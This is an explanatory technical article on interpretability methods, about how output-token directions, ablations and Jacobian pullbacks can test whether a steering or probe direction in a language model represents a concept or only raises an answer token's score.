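# Output-readout controls for probe directions: telling a latent representation from an output-token direction

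## What separates a representation of a concept from a direction that only raises an answer token?

An output-readout control tests the common claim that some direction in a language model's internal activations represents a concept, such as truth, a social norm or a goal. Researchers find these directions by running the model on labelled prompts and looking for a pattern of activity that differs between the labels. Often the prompts ask for an answer, which the model gives as a token (a word-piece in its vocabulary) such as A or B, Yes or No. The resulting direction may represent the concept, or it may only raise the score of the token that stood for the concept in those prompts. To find out which, researchers compare the direction with one built from the answer tokens alone, or they swap the meanings of the answers and see which way the same direction now pushes the model.

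The claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how researchers between 2016 and 2019 trained small classifiers to read syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a network's activations. They add that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. Much of the work in this field now aims to make models safer by steering them away from bad behaviour or monitoring them for it. If a monitor meant to detect falsehood instead tracks the answer letter B, it is of little use when the answers are not letters.

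### From hidden state to answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns every token of the prompt into a vector. The vector has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B, one of the models Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined in *What are They Thinking?* A stack of blocks, or layers, then updates each vector. In the usual description, given in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, each block consists of an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both take a linear projection of the running vector as input and add their result back to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer the hidden state or activation.

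After the last block, the model rescales the hidden state (final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

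Each row of the unembedding matrix is a vector in the same space as the final hidden state. *J-CoT* (2026), a paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, therefore treats the rows as final-layer directions, one per vocabulary entry. Because concepts and tokens share this space, a direction fitted for a concept may point wholly or partly along a token's direction.

The logit margin of token A over token B is (a − b) · h, where a and b are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix and h is the normalised final state. The vector a − b is the output direction. The probability of A divided by the probability of B equals e raised to the margin, so at a margin of 2, A is about 7.4 times as likely as B.

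Most fitted directions come from either a linear probe or a difference of means. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, adds a constant, and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The weights form the direction, and the language model stays unchanged. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models encode which of two events causes the other, describes the probe and the model's ordinary Yes or No as two readouts from the same run of the model. Difference of means needs no training and is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples.

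Reading a label off the hidden state shows only a correlation, so researchers intervene to test for an effect on behaviour. In steering by addition, they replace the hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the direction and α a strength, and let the remaining layers run. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for such interventions, defines a behaviour as a single number computed from the output scores, for instance the log-odds of a set of target tokens. This definition is sensible for engineering, but it means that a steering success, as people usually measure it, is a change in token scores.

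Ablation is the reverse operation. The researcher scales v to length 1 and subtracts (v · h)v from the hidden state h, which leaves no component along v. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that governs a behaviour should induce or amplify that behaviour, and ablating the direction should suppress it.

### Two readings of one direction

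Suppose a researcher fits a direction on prompts that ask whether a statement is true, with A for true and B for false. This assignment of tokens to answers is the answer code. The token that stood for the target concept during fitting, here A, is the target code. The direction classifies new statements well, and adding it makes the model answer A more often.

A probe direction may be a latent representation, which is an internal variable that carries the concept, that later computation uses, and that does not depend on which token reports the concept. Alternatively, it may be an output handle, which affects behaviour only by making particular output tokens more or less likely.

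| Test | Latent representation of truth | Output handle for A |
|---|---|---|
| Classify new statements, A still means true | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Add the direction, A still means true | More A | More A |
| Compare with random directions of equal length | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Add the direction after A has come to mean false | More B, the token that now means true | More A |
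| Add the direction where the answer is free text | Text shifts as if the statement were true | No consistent shift, perhaps a stray A |

Only the last two rows distinguish a concept representation from a direction that only raises an answer token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcomes in the fourth row "semantic-label following" and "extraction-index following". The index is the answer identifier's position in its list, so C, Z and 3 have the same index in the lists A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3.

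A direction that only raises an answer token is easiest to recognise at the last layer. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards calling one software tool instead of another. Editing the last layer at the last prompt token can only change the scores for the first token of the answer, because later tokens depend on the unedited prompt and the answer so far. Four of the fifteen tools had names that began with the token "get", so steering a weather request towards the news tool at the last layer raised a token the model was already about to write. Any information about news in the averaged hidden states could not affect the rest of the name. Across the eight main models, whenever the answer to such a request began with "get", the model completed the original tool's name.

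An output-token direction can also appear much earlier, because a model may settle on a token before writing it and carry that choice in the residual stream like any other variable. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines models that write multiple-choice questions. For a token in the question stem, it groups the hidden states by the answer position that the model is predicted to use, then subtracts one group's mean from the other's to get a steering vector from one option letter to another. The same arithmetic produces a truth direction. An output-token direction at this depth need not resemble any row of the unembedding matrix, since later layers still transform it, and working out its expected form requires the Jacobian of those layers.

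Some directions fit neither description because nothing downstream uses them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output. Ablating the components that fed only the probe collapsed its score and left the model's behaviour nearly unchanged, though a quarter of the outputs flipped in one of the four settings. Ablating the components that fed only the output flipped the generation in every case and barely changed the probe's score. So a probe can be accurate about a concept even when the model produces its answer through other components. This is why the definition of a latent representation includes use as well as presence.

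The claim that probes usually just read off the next token needs its own evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) probes models fine-tuned on a hidden concept, as in the word game Taboo. In some conditions the probes were nearly perfect even though the model's output head, applied to the hidden states, did not rank the concept's token highly. A limitation noted in the paper is that the probes might partly have recognised the individual fine-tuned checkpoints instead of the concepts.

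### Why the fitting prompts cannot decide

The design of the fitting set can make a concept indistinguishable from an answer token. Concept and token have four possible combinations: true with A, true with B, false with A, and false with B. If A always means true and the model answers correctly, the fitting prompts contain only true with A and false with B. The concept and token labels are then identical, so no analysis of such prompts, however many there are, can show which label the direction follows.

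Prompts that the model gets wrong help a little to distinguish a concept representation from an output-token direction, because the token the model is about to output differs from the correct label. A more accurate model provides fewer of these prompts.

A model that answers correctly must have computed somewhere whether the statement is true. It is unclear whether the fitted direction represents the result of that computation or the choice of answer token that the model computes from it.

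Held-out accuracy does not distinguish a representation of a concept from a direction that only raises an answer token, because the held-out prompts normally use the same answer code as the training prompts. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of benchmark contamination, notes that a probe trained to separate two sets of items will use anything that separates them. It also notes that, near the last layer, the final hidden state is by definition sufficient to determine the distribution over the next token. If the model answers well under a fixed code, a probe on that state could therefore score well from the upcoming answer letter alone.

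A steering gain by itself also does not show whether a direction represents a concept or only raises an answer token. Gao and colleagues fitted directions on NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation, with A, B and C standing for the three labels in that order. They measured how far steering moved the score margin towards the intended label, and separately how far it moved the margin towards the identifier that had stood for that label during fitting. Under the code used for fitting, both effects were 4.63, and both were positive for every test pair. The two figures have to agree because both measures use the same tokens under that code, so even a large, precise and consistent effect does not favour either reading.

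Those figures already have the average effect of random directions of equal length subtracted. Comparison with random directions, the third familiar piece of evidence, is a weak test in a large space. A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction, which is 1/64 for 4,096 coordinates. At the final normalised state, a random vector as long as the output direction therefore moves the margin by about 1/64 as much. Any direction that substantially affects the answer will have a larger effect than random ones, including a direction that only raises an answer token. In the tool-calling experiments of Wu and colleagues, steering switched 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs, depending on the model, while random vectors switched at most three of 210 pairs at any tested layer. This rules out the explanation that any large enough perturbation changes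 the call, but not the alternative Wu and colleagues themselves raise, that the direction only lifts the score of the target tool's name.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a more refined random control. It randomly splits the training examples into two groups and takes the difference between their mean activations. The resulting vector comes from real activations but matches no concept. However, the random split also mixes the answer tokens across the groups, so a direction that tracks the answer token A beats this control for the same reason as a direction that tracks truth.

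*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors from multiple-choice prompts often steered better when a particular letter stood for the positive option. The favoured letter was B for a dataset about an AI's willingness to accept correction and A for one about self-awareness. On datasets with Yes or No answers, steering could similarly depend on which word stands for the positive option.

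*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. A vector that simply made the model agreeable would also produce a "yes". To check for this, the paper follows a test from Lindsey (2025) and steers models on unrelated questions to which they firmly answer no. The answers mostly stayed no, with one exception for each model. Qwen said yes 22.7 per cent of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama said yes 11.2 per cent of the time when asked whether snakes have eyelids. However, the rate of yes answers rose far more on absurd questions closer in content to the original one. The check therefore rules out a vector that promotes "yes" in every context, but not one that does so in prompts resembling the experiment.

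A related confound can occur without a fixed option letter. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for correctness often pick up how much probability the model gives to an answer. They measured this preference over balanced orderings of the options, so that no letter was tied to the correct answer. They then trained correctness probes on two kinds of pairs with identical labelling rules. The model preferred the correct answer in the aligned pairs and the wrong answer in the conflicting pairs. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes from aligned pairs did better on the same held-out questions than picking the answer with the highest average log-probability, while probes from conflicting pairs did worse.

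Yu and colleagues also fitted probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model preferred. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, these probes chose the correct answer to 78.0 per cent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, against 50.0 per cent for the log-probability baseline. The aligned and conflicting sets used the pairs with the most extreme gaps in preference, so the reversal would be milder with ordinary training data. But the results still point to a confound that swapping the answer letters doesn't remove, because swapping separates a concept from its token but not from the model's preferred answer.

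### A model with four numbers

To make the ambiguity precise, let c be the concept, with value +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p be the answer code, with value +1 if A means true and −1 if A means false. The correct answer is A when cp = +1 and B when cp = −1.

The hidden state has four coordinates and starts as the early state (c, p, 0, 0). One block multiplies the first two coordinates and adds the product to the third, which gives the late state (c, p, cp, 0). The third coordinate is the planned token, with +1 for A and −1 for B. The last block adds the third coordinate to the fourth, so the final state is (c, p, cp, cp). The output direction for A over B is (0, 0, 0, 2) and there is no normalisation, so the logit margin is 2cp. The model answers every prompt correctly under either code.

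Now fit a direction with p = +1 throughout, as a study with one answer code would do.

| Statement | Early state | Late state | Final state | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, c = +1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| False, c = −1 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | −2 |

Subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones gives the direction (2, 0, 0, 0) at the early state and (2, 0, 2, 0) at the late state. Both directions classify perfectly, because their dot products with the corresponding states are 2c and 4c, which always have the correct sign. A linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights would find the same two directions up to length. At the late state, it would divide its weight equally between coordinates 1 and 3 because they take identical values on all the fitting prompts.

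Both directions also steer the model's answer. For a false statement, which the model would answer with B, adding the early direction at strength 1 turns (−1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), the early state of a true statement. Adding the late direction at strength 1 turns (−1, 1, −1, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 0), the late state of a true statement. The margin is +2 in both cases. At any strength α, the steered margin is −2 + 4α for either direction, so the answer flips to A once α exceeds one half. Ablating either direction at its own layer leaves a margin of 0, a tie between A and B.

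The routes still differ. The early direction changes only the concept coordinate. The next block multiplies the changed concept by the answer code, and the product determines the planned token. Coordinate 1 of the early state meets the definition of a latent representation because it carries c, the next block uses it, and its value does not depend on p.

The two parts of the late direction can be added separately to the late state of a false statement. Adding (2, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, −1, 0). The margin stays at −2 because the last block takes only coordinate 3 as input, and that coordinate is still −1. Adding (0, 0, 2, 0) gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), and the margin rises to +2 although the concept coordinate still marks the statement as false. The late direction therefore acts only through the planned token. Half of its squared length lies along the concept and contributes nothing to the margin.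 A probe could still read the concept from that coordinate without error, and a researcher might well report that the model represents truth at this layer, which would be correct about what is present but wrong as an account of what changes the answer.

While p stays at +1, changing α or adding prompts cannot distinguish the early direction from the late one, but setting p to −1 can. Real networks are more complicated than this example because they spread variables over thousands of coordinates, mix them, and rescale the state before the output. The example proves only that identical scores can come from different mechanisms, and does not show how often this happens.

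### What random labels test

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, now a well-known safeguard in probing, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the representation, which is a different problem from the one in this section. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

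Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task, which here uses random tags. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe, which has a hidden layer and so more room to memorise, reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's accuracy on the random tags shows how much of its score on the real tags could have come from memorisation.

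Other researchers have disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task forces a word like "love" to always be a noun or always be a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model was randomly initialised, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Both objections concern memorisation and don't address whether a concept and a token coincide in the data.

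The four-number model shows why the control task does not answer that question. Under the fitting code, each layer has only two distinct states. If every prompt is given a random label, about half of the prompts in each state will carry each label, so the best linear probe scores close to 50 per cent. With real labels it scores 100 per cent. Selectivity is therefore about 50 points for both the early and the late direction, the most a two-way task allows. Randomising the labels removes their link to both the concept and the token, so a probe that relied on either will fail on the control.

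Current work still uses these controls for their original purpose. Abdelwahab and colleagues randomise either the labels or the inputs, retrain the probe and check whether accuracy on the original test set falls sharply. They probe for ambition, envy and two other concepts in plain sentences that ask for no answer. The fitting set therefore contains no answer code that the direction could pick up, and the main risk is wording that reveals the label. The confound between concept and token arises instead in studies that fit their directions on prompts with a fixed set of answers.

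Control labels can be more informative if they preserve a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict from a hidden state whether the model will recover the right answer. A probe could score above chance just by inferring the state's position in the text, because some positions have higher success rates than others. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe can use position as fully as the real one. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest still beat this control. The average margin in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

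Shuffling the concept labels among prompts that share an answer token fails as a control when all prompts use the same answer code. Every prompt that the model correctly answers with A has the label true, so shuffling within that group changes nothing. The control probe is then identical to the real probe, and selectivity is zero whether the direction follows truth or follows A. The fitting data contain no correct answers that pair true with another token or false with A, and relabelling the probe's training targets cannot add them.

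Braun addressed a similar problem by requiring two controls: a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier an analyst can build from the surface differences between the two sets. For answer tokens, the counterpart of the second control is the strongest direction an analyst can build from the tokens themselves.

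## How is the answer token's own output direction used as a control?

The unembedding matrix contains a direction that favours one answer token over another but doesn't encode the concept. A researcher can add this direction to the hidden state in place of the fitted one and count how many answers change. If it changes as many answers as the fitted direction does, a preference for the token is enough to explain the steering result. If it changes fewer, the fitted direction has an effect that the tokens' unembedding rows don't.

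### Building the direction

If A stood for true and B for false in the fitting prompts, the starting point is the output direction a − b, the row for A minus the row for B. A and B have to be the exact tokens the model would write at that point, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for a letter with and without a leading space.

The difference a − b applies to the state after the final normalisation, while steering changes the state before it. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, this step divides the hidden state h by its root mean square, rms(h), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight called the gain. With g for the vector of gains and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the logit margin is

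(a − b) · (g ⊙ h) / rms(h) = (g ⊙ (a − b)) · h / rms(h).

The direction to add to h is therefore g ⊙ (a − b). Since rms(h) is positive and the same for both tokens, it affects the size of the margin but not its sign.

Leaving out the gain weakens the control. In Gemma 3 4B, Wu and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.81 between a token's raw row and the same row scaled by the gain. At equal length, the raw row therefore raises the token's logit about 81 per cent as much as the scaled row does.

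The researcher then rescales the output direction so that it moves the hidden state as far as the fitted direction did, adds it at the same layer and token position, and scores the same test items by the same rule. It is best to fix the strength in advance, as Gao and colleagues did when they set the direction, layer, position and strength before testing any answer code. Otherwise a researcher could tune the fitted direction and leave the control at a strength where it does badly.

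The row for A alone would also raise A's score, but it makes a weaker control. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that a single row mostly lies along a direction shared by all tokens. Moving along this shared direction raises all the logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. For example, if A's row is a = (3, 1) and B's is b = (3, −1), a step of length 1 along a raises A's logit by 3.16 and B's by 2.53, so the margin grows by only 0.63. A step of the same length along a − b raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 1, so the margin grows by 2.

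Reporting only the cosine between the fitted direction and the output direction is a weak substitute for steering, because even a small cosine can be well above chance. For random directions, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B. The average absolute value is slightly lower, about 0.8/√d, and Wu and colleagues measured averages of 0.011 to 0.015 in their models. In instruction-tuned models, their fitted directions at the last layer had average cosines of 0.12 to 0.24 with the output direction, many times the chance level.

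At the last layer, apart from the rescaling, the margin depends only on the component along the output direction. Even when the cosine is only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees, that small component can produce the entire effect, as it does in the tool-calling experiments below. The cosine therefore cannot replace the steering comparison.

### Answers of several tokens

The output direction compares two tokens, but many answers are longer than one token. The usual solution is to use the first token of each answer. This fails when both answers start with the same token, because the difference between the rows is then zero and can't serve as a control. Among the tools of Wu and colleagues, four have names that start with "get", which rules out 12 of the 210 ordered pairs.

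Summing the rows of all the tokens in a name avoids the zero. Wu and colleagues tried this when they measured alignment, and it made little difference. The average cosine was 0.185 for full names and 0.190 for first tokens in Gemma 3 4B, and 0.249 and 0.243 in Qwen 3 4B. The sum is awkward for steering, though, because adding it once at the last prompt token raises the logits of all the name's tokens together, when the model should write only the first one next.

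It is cleaner to rename the answers so that each starts with a different token, and Wu and colleagues also did this. They scored both first tokens and whole names, and the two scores can differ widely. On a list from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, three tools in each domain shared a first token. Last-layer steering of Gemma 3 4B produced the target's first token in all 30 test pairs but the full target name in only 37 per cent of them.

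### The tool-calling experiments

Wu and colleagues wrote three requests for each of fifteen tools, covering tasks such as weather, alarms and translation. The prompt listed the tools, gave the request and opened the tool call, so the model's next token would begin the tool's name. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two of the requests to get a tool vector. The fitted direction from one tool to another is the difference between their vectors. They scaled this direction to 0.7 times its length and tested it on the third request.

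Their success rates of 56 to 78 per cent come from steering at the last layer. Without steering, the eight models named the target in at most 1 per cent of the 210 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each target tool appears in 14 of them. If the choice of tools is treated as random, the uncertainty grows to about 20 percentage points either way.

The names beginning with "get" limit these scores because they share a first token. The other eleven tools each have their own first token, and each can be the target for 14 other tools, which makes 154 pairs. A request for one of those eleven can also be switched to one "get" tool, the one the model completes by default, which adds 11. Steering could therefore switch at most 165 pairs, or 79 per cent, and the best models came within four pairs of that limit. This suggests that last-layer steering works through the first token, as does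 a test with tool descriptions in which the tools had anonymous names, from tool_00 to tool_14. Steering switched 187 to 209 of 210 pairs in seven models when the names were readable, but at most two with the anonymous names, which share their first token.

To find out whether the fitted direction does anything else, Wu and colleagues compared it with the output direction at eight depths in three models. For a given layer and pair, they moved the hidden state the same distance along every direction. The table gives results for the list of renamed tools, where no two names share a first token.

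| Model | Layer (depth) | Fitted direction | Fitted direction without its output part | Output direction | Target's row alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 (61%) | 108 | 101 | 37 | 13 |
| | 23 (70%) | 170 | 101 | 203 | 171 |
| | 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24 (69%) | 123 | 103 | 69 | 47 |
| | 28 (80%) | 183 | 147 | 175 | 133 |
| | 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 | 210 |
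| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 (52%) | 63 | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| | 19 (61%) | 121 | 110 | 72 | 57 |
| | 22 (71%) | 160 | 130 | 197 | 150 |
| | 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 | 210 |

*Calls switched to the target tool, out of 210, in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.*

At the last layer, the output direction switched every pair and beat the fitted direction in all three models. In the middle layers, the fitted direction did better. It switched almost three times as many calls as the output direction at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven times as many at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

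The fitted direction clearly outperforms the output direction only in a narrow range of layers, where steering is also weaker than at the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B this range is a single tested layer, since steering hardly worked at layer 16 and the output direction was ahead again by layer 23. Still, the result is consistent across models and tool lists. A separate run with stronger steering, on 100 pairs from the original list, shows the same pattern. At layer 23 of Qwen 3 4B, the fitted direction switched 46 per cent of calls and the output direction switched none. At the last layer, the fitted direction switched 67 per cent and the output direction 78 per cent.

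The last two columns show that the outcome can depend on whether the control uses both rows. At layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted direction beats the target's row alone by 160 to 150 but loses to the output direction, which uses both rows, by 197 to 160. A study that used only the target's row would have counted that layer as a win. The same limitation applies to one of the paper's own checks. Wu and colleagues had picked the layers with the largest advantage on the same requests they used for evaluation, so they repeated the comparison at those layers on held-out requests. The fitted direction won every time, for instance by 87 to 5 in Gemma 3 4B, but they compared it only with the target's row.

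### Removing the output-aligned part

Researchers can also remove the fitted direction's component along the output direction, rescale the remainder to the fitted direction's original length and steer with it. If the fitted direction works only because of that component, steering with the remainder should have no effect.

Wu and colleagues found this at the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the fitted direction there has a cosine of 0.13 with the output direction, yet removing that component cut the number of switches from 187 to 1. At layer 20, the same removal eliminated 7 of 108 switches. They then removed the components along the output rows of all fifteen tools, using the original list. At the layers with the largest advantage, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches remained, while at the last layer at most two pairs still switched.

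A smaller test on 30 pairs at the last layer split each fitted direction into a part along the target token's row and a remainder. The aligned part was only 7 to 17 per cent of the direction's length. In Qwen 3 4B, the whole direction switched 93 per cent of the calls, but neither part switched any at its natural length. The aligned part switched all of them when scaled up to the length of the whole direction. At its natural length, the aligned part raises the target's logit about as much as the whole direction does, so the remainder must help in another way, presumably by lowering the original tool's score. This is another reason to build the control from two rows.

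Wu and colleagues also added a constant directly to the logit of the target's first token, bypassing the hidden state. Adding 20 switched 23 per cent of 30 pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 67 per cent in Qwen 3 4B, while steering switched 80 and 93 per cent respectively. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, if the steering took place at the last layer, as in the main experiment, it also acted only through the first token's scores and may have shifted them further or lowered the competing token as well.

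In a further experiment, they ran two requests for different tools and copied the difference between the hidden states into one of the runs. The full difference restored at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' logits at 29 layers across five models. At those layers, the part along the fitted direction achieved 30 to 84 per cent of the full effect. So the fitted direction lies along something the model uses to separate the two calls. But the outcome is again a difference between first-token logits, and either a planned tool name or a representation of what the tool does would change it.

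In all of these tests, Wu and colleagues used the last layer's row, scaled by the final gain, as the control at every depth. They did not use a Jacobian to map it back through the layers in between.

### Directions from sets of words

Some behaviours have no fixed pair of answers. A model that refuses a question may begin with "No", "I" or "Unfortunately". Galeone and colleagues therefore average the unembedding rows of several typical opening words and subtract the same average for the opposite behaviour. Their refusal direction in Gemma 2-2B is the mean of the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the mean for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Their formula uses the raw rows without the gain.

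The method works very well when the behaviour is a choice of token. Gemma 2-2B wraps its JSON output in code fences unless told otherwise. Adding the unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the fence marker at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences on every test query. None of 100 random directions did so, nor did any of ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens. Including the unrelated pairs is useful because it rules out the possibility that any push along unembedding rows would have the same effect.

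They then asked the model about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe and the difference of means both separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But steering with the difference of means made the model refuse less and make up more. Steering worked better with a direction from the vocabulary that contrasted cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". It cut fabrication on 100 invented entities from about 70 to about 40 per cent, with no false refusals on 50 real ones.

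The difference of means had a cosine of 0.11 with the contrast between cautious and confident openers, and −0.06 with the refusal direction. For code fences, a direction fitted to activations was also nearly orthogonal to the one from the vocabulary. A low cosine with the output tokens is therefore weak evidence that a fitted direction represents something the model acts on, since the hallucination direction also had a low cosine and did not help reduce fabrication.

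Galeone and colleagues put more weight on a third cosine, 0.12, between the cautious-opener contrast and the refusal direction. They found values of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, with almost no change from instruction tuning, and read this as a stable property of how language models separate knowing from acting. Overlap between the word lists is a simpler explanation for part of the cosine. "I" is on the promoted side of both contrasts, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on different sides. If the rows were equally long and orthogonal apart from a component common to all of them, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Every model was tested with the same lists, so they may also explain some of the stability. When a control is built from sets of words, it is worth checking how much the result changes with other words.

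### The blind spot

The four-number model from the previous section shows that a comparison with the raw output direction can miss a direction's effect on the answer. The model's late difference of means, (2, 0, 2, 0), has a cosine of 0 with the output direction, (0, 0, 0, 2). Yet the late direction does change the answer, and only through the planned token in the third coordinate, which the last block adds to the fourth. A researcher who relied on the cosine would wrongly conclude that the late direction is unrelated to the answer token.

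Steering with the output direction would still expose the problem here. When it is scaled to the same length as the fitted direction and added to the late state of a false statement, it raises the margin from −2 to 3.66, more than the fitted direction does. This works because the last block changes the fourth coordinate only by adding the plan.

If the last block also erases the fourth coordinate before writing the plan there, the model's own answers stay the same, because that coordinate was already 0. But adding the output direction at the late state now has no effect, while adding the fitted direction still flips the answer. The fitted direction has no output-aligned part, so projecting out the output direction changes nothing. These results are an extreme form of what Wu and colleagues found in the middle layers, and here they come from a direction that acts only through a planned token.

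Real layers interfere with what earlier layers have written, though they do not erase it so neatly. Wu and colleagues found that the last layer's MLP usually narrows the gap between the tool the model is about to name and its rival. It did so in 27 of 32 runs on Gemma 3 4B and in 30 of 32 on Qwen 3 4B.

There is also some evidence that models hold information about the upcoming token in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. On five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and naming the next weekday, this recovered no correct answers in layers 0 to 15. A small neural network, trained to adjust the state before the unembedding, recovered more than 70 per cent at layer 15. Some of that success may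 come from the added network, because it reached 100 per cent on the geography questions when the model answered only 60 per cent correctly, so it cannot merely have been decoding the model's planned answer.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, measured directions for the coming token without using the unembedding matrix. They asked three models questions such as what month comes four months after May, grouped the final hidden states by the month the model was about to name, and subtracted the group means. Adding these vectors at the last token steered the answer mainly in the last third of the layers. The fitted directions in the tool-calling experiments start to work slightly earlier, at about half to two thirds of the depth, but the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that the fitted directions carry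 something other than a planned name.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their steering direction does more than raise the score of the target's name. Their results rule out that it works in the middle layers simply by having a component along the name's output row. But the direction could still work by changing a plan to write the name, held in coordinates that later layers translate into that row.

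Another of their experiments suggests that the hidden state contains more than such a plan. They replayed conversations with an airline booking assistant under two sets of anonymous tool names, so that each tool was called by a different letter in each set. Probes trained under one set of names identified the tool about as well under the other, with accuracies from 57 to 89 per cent. A probe that relied on the letter would have failed. But they kept the tool descriptions the same and did not test steering with these probes. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden state contains information about the tool that is independent of its name, but not that the model's call depends on that information.

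## How is the output direction carried back to an earlier layer?

At an earlier layer, a fair control is the direction that the later layers turn into a higher score for A over B. This direction is the gradient of the logit margin with respect to the earlier hidden state. It equals the transposed Jacobian of the later layers times the output direction, and is called the pulled-back output direction, or pullback.

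### Deriving the pullback

Let h be the hidden state at the layer where the researcher wants to steer, and let f be all the later layers, so that z = f(h) is the final state before normalisation. The Jacobian J is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ, the rate at which coordinate i of z changes with coordinate j of h. Adding a small vector δ to h therefore changes z by about Jδ.

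Write u for g ⊙ (a − b), the output direction with the gains included. The logit margin is u · z / rms(z), and its gradient with respect to z is

(u − (u · ẑ)ẑ) / rms(z),

where ẑ is z scaled to length 1. The subtracted term comes from the normalisation. Stretching z along its own direction multiplies u · z and rms(z) by the same factor and leaves the margin unchanged, so the gradient can't have a component along z. If z is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), for example, the bracket comes to (0.64, −0.48). Raising the second coordinate lowers the margin, even though u ignores that coordinate, because it increases the root mean square.

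A small change δ at the earlier layer changes the margin by the dot product of this gradient with Jδ. Moving J to the other side of the dot product gives the gradient with respect to h:

q = Jᵀ(u − (u · ẑ)ẑ) / rms(z).

In the four-number model, the pullback shows an overlap with the late difference of means that the raw output direction misses. The margin is twice the sum of the third and fourth coordinates of the late state, so the late pullback is (0, 0, 2, 2) for every prompt and under either answer code. Its cosine with the late difference of means, (2, 0, 2, 0), is 0.5, while the raw output direction's cosine was 0. Adding the pullback to the late state of a false statement raises the margin from −2 to 6. Adding the difference of means, which has the same length, raises it to 2, and adding the raw output direction scaled to that length raises it to 3.66.

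The raw output direction was useless in the variant where the last block first erases the fourth coordinate, because of that erasure. The pullback in this variant is (0, 0, 2, 0). It has a cosine of 0.71 with the difference of means and, when scaled to the same length as before, raises the margin to 3.66.

### Computing and averaging the gradient

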